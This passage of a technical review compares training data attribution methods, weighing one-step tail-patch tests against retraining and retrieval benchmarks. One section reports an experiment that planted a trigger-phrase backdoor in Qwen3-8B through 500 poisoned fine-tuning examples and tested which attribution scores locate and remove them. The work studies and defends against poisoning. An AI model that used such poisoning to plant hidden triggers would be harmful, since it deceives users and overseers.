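They also tested a gradient dot product from a single checkpoint on the same removals, in six such short stretches across the two model sizes. Its LDS was close to zero, while MAGIC's ranged from 0.57 to 0.99. This strongly supports the narrow reading, because the dot product failed where an accurate first-order prediction was clearly possible. However, it may have failed partly because it ignores the optimizer.

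For the 86-million-parameter model, MAGIC's LDS fell to −0.08 when Lee and colleagues extended the stretch to 400 steps. They also used smaller batches for longer stretches, so either change could have caused the drop. MAGIC remained accurate for 2,000 steps on the ResNet-9, so there is no fixed number of steps after which it must fail. Smoothness may explain part of the difference between the two models. Lee and colleagues tried to stabilize the calculation with stronger damping in the optimizer, but the model then solved none of 200 test problems, down from 189. Making a run smooth enough for MAGIC can therefore prevent the model from learning the behavior one wants to explain.

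Even the accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings of the same blocks of text correlated at most 0.09. Patterns across kinds of data were more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts consistently made up more than twice their expected share of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

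Lee and colleagues then continued training the larger model for eight epochs, leaving out one kind of data each time. Without worked examples, it solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. Without the arithmetic facts, it solved 126. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to write its answers.

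## Whether a short run can stand in for retraining

Retraining large models to check attribution methods takes too much compute, but one more training step takes almost none. Researchers who work with such models have therefore started to compare methods by the effect of a single step. This test can stand in for retraining if it ranks the methods in the same order, even if it measures a different effect.

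The best evidence that a short run can stand in for retraining comes from experiments on GPT-2 with a few closely related methods. But there are reasons to expect the two tests to rank methods differently.

### What one training step rewards

Take one step of plain gradient descent on a training example z. With learning rate η, the parameters move by −η∇L(z), and the query's loss f changes by

change in f = −η ∇f · ∇L(z) + ½η² ∇L(z)ᵀ H_f ∇L(z) + smaller terms

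Here H_f is the curvature of the query's loss. If η is small, only the first term matters, and the curvature of the training loss doesn't appear. The gradient dot product therefore ranks examples perfectly in this test, and no other method can choose examples that lower the query's loss more. For examples A and B from the first section, the dot product has a cosine similarity of 1 with the effects of one step. The undamped influence function's similarity is only 0.47, even though it predicts exactly where training ends up.

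In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues derived the same first term and tested how small the step has to be. They compared the dot product with the exact result of one step for logistic regression on images of clothing, at learning rates from 0.01 to 1. Agreement fell for the loss as the step grew, but stayed high for the logit, the raw score a model gives a class before converting it to a probability, because the logit in logistic regression is linear in the parameters. The second term also grows with the square of the gradient's length, so the approximation tends to fail first for examples with very large gradients.

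With another optimizer, the test favours a different score. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size, so the effect of one step is a dot product with each entry rescaled. If that typical size is the square root of the curvature, as a common approximation implies, it is 1 in A's direction and 0.1 in B's, and one step gives A an effect of 0.1 and B an effect of 0.5. Plain gradient descent needs 17 steps to put B ahead. Adam also has momentum, and at the usual setting only a tenth of each step comes from the newest gradient. The rest adds much the same change to every measured effect, which doesn't affect a correlation but can distort a cosine similarity.

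Taking several steps makes the result depend on the curvature of the training loss, because the gradients of the other examples begin to oppose the change the candidate caused. Using a large batch doesn't have this effect, since the other examples add the same change whichever candidate is tested. It does shrink the candidate's weight, to a thousandth in a batch of 1,000. Under plain gradient descent, the test therefore still favours the dot product, but the effects may be too small to measure.

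### The tail-patch score

The best-known one-step test comes from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on two passes through C4, a collection of 365 million passages of web text, and wanted to find the passages behind its factual answers. Their 5,415 queries were prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", each with the correct answer. They considered retraining impossible at this scale and measured the tail-patch score instead:

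1. For one query, take the ten training passages that a method ranks highest.
2. Start from the final checkpoint and take one training step on one of these passages, with the same settings as in pretraining.
3. Measure how much the probability of the answer rises.
4. Return to the final checkpoint, repeat this for the other nine passages, and average the ten changes.
5. Average over all the queries.

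This test takes about 54,000 separate steps for each method. Chang and colleagues also used a second model to judge whether a passage states the fact, and computed the mean reciprocal rank of the first passage that does. Gecko is a model that finds texts with similar meanings. TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' own method, corrects both gradients for their typical size and for directions that many queries share, then scales each to the same length.

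| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 was the best at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer two and a half times as much as training on BM25's. In a separate search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the score was 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar retrieved and 0.52% for sentences labelled as stating the fact. Park and colleagues had found much the same by retraining mT5-small. In both the one-step test and retraining, the documents that state a fact are often not the ones that affect the model most.

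The poor result for the gradient dot product seems to contradict the argument about one step. Chang and colleagues explain that without scaling gradients to a common length, the method often picks long, irrelevant passages, which tend to have large gradients. But they also ran their test with Adafactor, a relative of Adam that needs less memory, rather than with a small step of plain gradient descent. Adafactor's standard version limits the overall size of an update. If that limit applied, a passage with a huge gradient could move the model no further than any other passage, and only the direction of its gradient mattered. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so the choice of optimizer may have given it the advantage that the dot product has under plain gradient descent.

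### What the tail-patch score leaves out

The tail-patch score measures the effect of training further on an example, while retraining measures the effect of removing the example from the training data. For a very small step, this difference in sign hardly matters, because a step away from the example has the opposite effect of a step towards it. It matters more that the model has usually trained on the example before. If it already fits the example, as with Q in the first section, another step on it changes nothing.

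Chang and colleagues saw a possible sign of this problem. TrackStar's top passages stated a fact less often when it appeared at least 10,000 times in C4 than when it was moderately common. They suggest that the model learned the very common facts early, so their gradients were small by the final checkpoint. A tail-patch test can't detect that the method missed the original source, because a training step on that source would also have little effect.

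The score also depends only on the examples at the top of the ranking. A method could put the ten most helpful examples first, rank all the others backwards, and still get the best possible score. The test therefore doesn't show whether a method can find harmful or mislabelled data.

Even a top-ranked passage may have a large effect that isn't specific to the query. The 8-billion-parameter model output "English" when prompted for the language of the French word "Présent". One of TrackStar's top-ranked passages for this answer repeats a website notice that an entry is only available in English and a few other languages. A training step on this passage would probably make "English" a more likely answer to many questions. The passage would still get a good tail-patch score, because the score doesn't measure what else the step changes.

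Averaging changes in probability also gives more weight to queries whose answers the model already finds likely. If the model gives an answer a probability of 50%, lowering its loss by 0.01 raises the probability by about 0.5 percentage points. If the probability is 0.1%, the same fall in loss raises it by only about 0.001 percentage points. Working well on facts the model barely knows would therefore add little to a method's score.

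### Several tests on the same methods

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared the tail-patch score with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). LoRIF is an influence function that stores gradients in heavily compressed form so that it works on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its closest competitor, LoGRA, compresses gradients by random projection.

To compute the LDS, Li, Le and colleagues trained GPT2-small (124 million parameters) on 100 random halves of a Wikipedia dataset with 232,585 passages, using five seeds for each half. They used 487 other passages as queries. They also measured tail-patch scores for this model at various settings of each method. The two scores rose together almost linearly, except for representation similarity, which compares internal activations instead of gradients. The researchers concluded that the tail-patch score can replace the LDS for models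 too large to retrain.

They then used it on OLMo-3-7B, with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, and Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million. They changed the test to take one step on all the top-ranked examples together, a shortcut from their own *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025). They had to tune the learning rate and batch size by hand because they couldn't reproduce the very large batches of the original training. The table gives the highest score for each method, with 95% confidence intervals from resampling the queries.

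| Method | LDS, GPT2-small | Tail-patch score, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 ± 0.013 | not reported |
| LoRIF | 0.343 ± 0.012 | 0.99% ± 0.07 |
| LoGRA | 0.312 ± 0.012 | 0.55% ± 0.04 |
| TrackStar | 0.262 ± 0.012 | not reported |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 ± 0.010 | 0.41% ± 0.04 |
| Representation similarity | 0.010 ± 0.009 | 0.14% ± 0.04 |

On Apertus-70B, the tail-patch score was 0.39% ± 0.04 for LoRIF and 0.18% ± 0.04 for LoGRA.

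All the methods with results in both columns rank in the same order, but the gaps between them differ greatly. The gradient dot product reached 18% of LoGRA's LDS on GPT2-small and 75% of LoGRA's tail-patch score on OLMo-3-7B. The models and the amount of compression also differ, so the choice of test may not fully explain the change. Still, we would expect this pattern if testing with a single step favours scores that ignore curvature. A method that predicts one step only slightly better than the dot product could predict retraining far better, or no better.

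### Leave-one-out and group removal

Li, Le and colleagues also ran an unusually careful leave-one-out test. They limited the training set to 1,024 passages and chose 50 of them at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT2-small once on all the data and once more for each chosen passage, with only that passage removed, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their initialization and batch order. They also switched off dropout and left a gap in the batch where the removed passage had been, so that later batches stayed the same.

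The Spearman correlation between the scores and the seed-averaged effects over the 50 passages, averaged over 487 queries, was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377). The intervals come from resampling the queries, so they don't include the uncertainty from using only 50 passages and 50 seeds. LoRIF also had the higher LDS, but with only two methods, two unrelated tests would rank them the same way half the time.

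Another experiment, on the full dataset, removed the passages that a method ranked highest or lowest for each of ten queries and retrained with three seeds. It then measured the query's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The table shows the change in perplexity for LoRIF minus the change for LoGRA, with 95% intervals. A positive difference favours LoRIF when the highest-ranked passages are removed, and a negative difference favours it when the lowest-ranked are removed.

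| Passages removed | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.02) |
| 1% | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.02) |
| 10% | 0.24 (−0.06 to 0.58) | −0.15 (−0.22 to −0.08) |
| 25% | 0.40 (0.02 to 0.86) | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.06) |

LoRIF and LoGRA both found passages that mattered. Retraining without the top 1% raised perplexity by nearly 3 points for either method, and retraining without the bottom 1% lowered it by about 0.6 or 0.7. But the differences between the methods were clearest for the lowest-ranked passages, which a tail-patch test never uses. For the top 128 passages, the closest this experiment comes to a tail-patch test, there was no clear difference after retraining. On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF's tail-patch score was almost twice LoGRA's, but it is unknown whether retraining that model would show any difference between their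 highest-ranked passages.

### What a few related methods can show

The close relation between LDS and tail-patch scores is useful evidence, but it covers a narrow range of methods. Each point is one method at one setting, and LoGRA and LoRIF each appear at several levels of compression. Heavier compression discards gradient information, which makes the ranking worse for almost any purpose. Two tests can therefore rank the compression levels of one formula similarly even if they rank different formulas differently.

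Representation similarity, the only method in the comparison that doesn't use gradients, deviated most from the relation between tail-patch score and LDS. Li, Le and colleagues suspect that it doesn't pick the examples that would change the parameters most in one step. That explanation is reasonable, but if it is right, the relation depends on the type of method, so we can't assume that a good tail-patch score predicts a good LDS for a new type.

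The evidence supports using tail-patch scores to tune a gradient method on a model like GPT2-small, for example to choose how much to compress the gradients. The evidence is much weaker for using them to choose between the gradient dot product and influence functions, because the two tests have different built-in biases. Wei and colleagues had already found that the dot product did better in short runs on small datasets, although influence functions usually do better in retraining tests. No one has compared the two tests on models with billions of parameters.

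### Which change the user has in mind

Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that many such disagreements reflect differences in what the tests measure rather than errors. They define a test's counterfactual specification as the behaviour measured, the change made to the data and the training that follows. An LDS test measures an output after removing random halves of the data and retraining, while a tail-patch test measures a probability after one added training step on a top-ranked example. The two specifications differ in all three parts, so attribution scores that are perfect for one test could still do badly on the other.

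In an experiment with logistic regression, Kendall's correlation between the one-step ranking and the ranking from the inverse curvature matrix was only 0.043. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it was 0.058. The rankings were more alike at the top. For logistic regression, the two rankings shared 38% of their top 5%, compared with about 5% by chance. A test that uses only top-ranked examples can therefore miss most of the disagreement, although most of the examples in the top 5% still differed.

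The ranking also depended on which behaviour was measured. When Li, Zhao and colleagues kept the single step but measured the correct class's logit instead of the loss, the correlation between the logit and loss rankings was 0.408 for logistic regression. A ranking based on the loss may therefore mislead a developer who wants to know why a model chose an answer, whether it is tested by retraining or by a short run.

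They also retrained models after removing the examples that different scores picked out. In one experiment, they gave 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images wrong labels and used 5,000 correctly labelled images as queries. They then removed the 10% of training images scored as most harmful and retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch. With TracIn, test accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points when the scores explained the logit and by 1.1 points when they explained the loss. With influence functions computed using LiSSA, explaining the loss worked better than explaining the logit.

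These figures come from three runs each and are quite noisy. Removing a random 1% of the images lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, while removing a random 5% lowered it by only 0.8. A gap of a point or two between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

The effects were much larger in an experiment on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to give a chosen wrong answer when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. This backdoor worked 81% of the time. They ranked the training examples with several methods, removed the top 500, and fine-tuned again. The table shows results for scores computed for the logit of the wrong answer.

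| Examples removed | Share of the 500 poisoned examples found | Backdoor success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn's top 500 | 84% | 5% |
| Gradient dot product's top 500 | 22% | 80% |
| TRAK's top 500 | 20% | 81% |
| Random 500 | 11% | 81% |
| All 500 poisoned examples | 100% | 5% |

The dot product uses only the finished model, so it should be the best predictor of what one more small step of plain gradient descent would do. But retraining without the examples it ranked highest left the backdoor almost intact. TracIn, which also uses earlier checkpoints, found nearly all the poisoned examples that mattered. The dot product likely failed because the finished model had already learned most of the poisoned examples, so their gradients had become small. In that case, a one-step test would have rated the dot product above TracIn, even though the dot product failed the retraining test.

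The removal test is also coarse. Removing 84% of the poisoned examples worked as well as removing all of them, and removing 22% hardly differed from removing none, so the test can't rank methods that all find most of the poisoned examples or all find few of them. Li, Zhao and colleagues also varied what the scores explain. When they used TracIn to explain the loss on the whole response, the backdoor still worked 56% of the time on average after removal, and results varied widely between seeds.

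### Finding documents or changing the model

Some users want to know which document contains the fact the model just stated, rather than a prediction about retraining or the next training step. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that researchers usually justify new methods by how well they agree with targets such as leave-one-out retraining. They argue that because these targets are noisy, agreement "does not guarantee better retrieval". They therefore built a benchmark called CATT to test retrieval directly.

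Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts that it could not have learned elsewhere. In one task, made-up functions return a fixed made-up value. In another, invented rules send objects to one of two queues. This let them vary one property of the data at a time, such as how many documents teach each fact. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that a method ranks among its top N.

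With 50 functions, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 to 0.07 as the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. When Yu and colleagues added documents that imitated the wording of the queries but described other functions, TRAK's recall was close to zero throughout and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06. BM25's recall still averaged 0.96, but they concede that the unusual function names make the task easy for a word search.

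They traced much of the failure to the gradients of individual words. With p for the probability the model gives the correct next token, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)])

If the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the factor 1 − p multiplies that token's gradient by 0.01, so the tokens that state a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing to the score. Yu and colleagues removed this factor by using the negative log-odds as the loss. They also scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all its tokens. For the gradient dot product, average recall on the functions rose from 0.07 to 1.00.

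High recall on this benchmark is a different goal from agreement with leave-one-out effects. When 50 documents state the same fact, each has a leave-one-out effect near zero, but the benchmark counts all 50 as correct answers.

Yu and colleagues then checked their changes by retraining, using the facts and model from Park and colleagues' experiment. They chose 50 facts that mT5-small had learned in fine-tuning, removed 11,522 training examples (as many as were labelled as stating any of the 50 facts), and fine-tuned again with eight seeds. The last column gives the fall in accuracy on those facts, with standard errors.

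| Examples removed | Share of labelled examples removed | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled examples | 100% | 9 ± 3 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 ± 5 |
| TRAK, as published | 13% | 8 ± 2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 ± 4 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 17% | 30 ± 2 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top tokens | 28% | 46 ± 3 |
| Gradient dot product, as published | 8% | 7 ± 3 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds and top tokens | 18% | 23 ± 2 |

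Removing every labelled example did less damage than removing the examples EK-FAC chose, most of which don't state the facts. BM25 is therefore better for finding a source to cite, and EK-FAC is better for making the model stop giving an answer. But removing EK-FAC's choices also lowered accuracy by about 14 points on facts outside the 50 but of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces, probably because some of the removed examples teach the general form of an answer.

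In Yu and colleagues' retraining test, removing the examples chosen by the published version of TRAK did no better than removing the labelled examples. Park and colleagues had found TRAK far better than both the labelled examples and BM25. Yu and colleagues used one model instead of an ensemble, removed the same number of examples for every method, and compared accuracy with that of models retrained on all the data. Apparently the ranking of methods can change even between two versions of a retraining test.

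The change of loss also matters for one-step tests. A real training step uses cross-entropy, so the factor 1 − p reduces the effect of tokens the model already predicts well. Dropping that factor from a score should make it worse at predicting one small step of plain gradient descent, but when models were retrained, it increased the damage from removal for all three methods, almost fivefold for TRAK. If a one-step test does favour the published scores, anyone relying on it would have rejected a change that improved the scores under retraining.

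### An experiment that would settle it

Retraining is the part of a direct comparison that takes more compute, and Vary and colleagues have already published the outputs of networks retrained on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10. Someone could take finished networks of the same kind and continue training them on each of those halves for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. The removed data, the queries and the measured output would be the same as for retraining, and only the starting point and length of training would differ. Computing each method's LDS at every length would show whether the ranking of the methods approaches their ranking under retraining, and after how many steps.

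The choice of methods would matter more than their number. The experiment should include pairs of methods whose ranking could be expected to differ between a short run and retraining, such as the gradient dot product and an influence function with little damping, or cross-entropy and log-odds scores. It should also include methods that use several training checkpoints and at least one that doesn't use gradients. Several compression settings of one method should count as a single method. The comparison would need confidence intervals that account for the choice of subsets, seeds and queries. It would also need to be repeated with Adam, since changing the optimizer alone can change which score does better in a one-step test.

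Short runs would be a reasonable substitute for retraining on similar networks if both tests ranked all of these methods in the same order. They would not be if the dot product ranked first after ten steps but not after retraining, even if the scores of LoGRA and LoRIF agreed closely. Language models would need their own version of the experiment, because the relation between the two tests may change with model size and with how thoroughly a model has learned its data. Retraining even one model with a few billion parameters would help, if it were done without the examples chosen by two methods that a tail-patch test ranks far apart.
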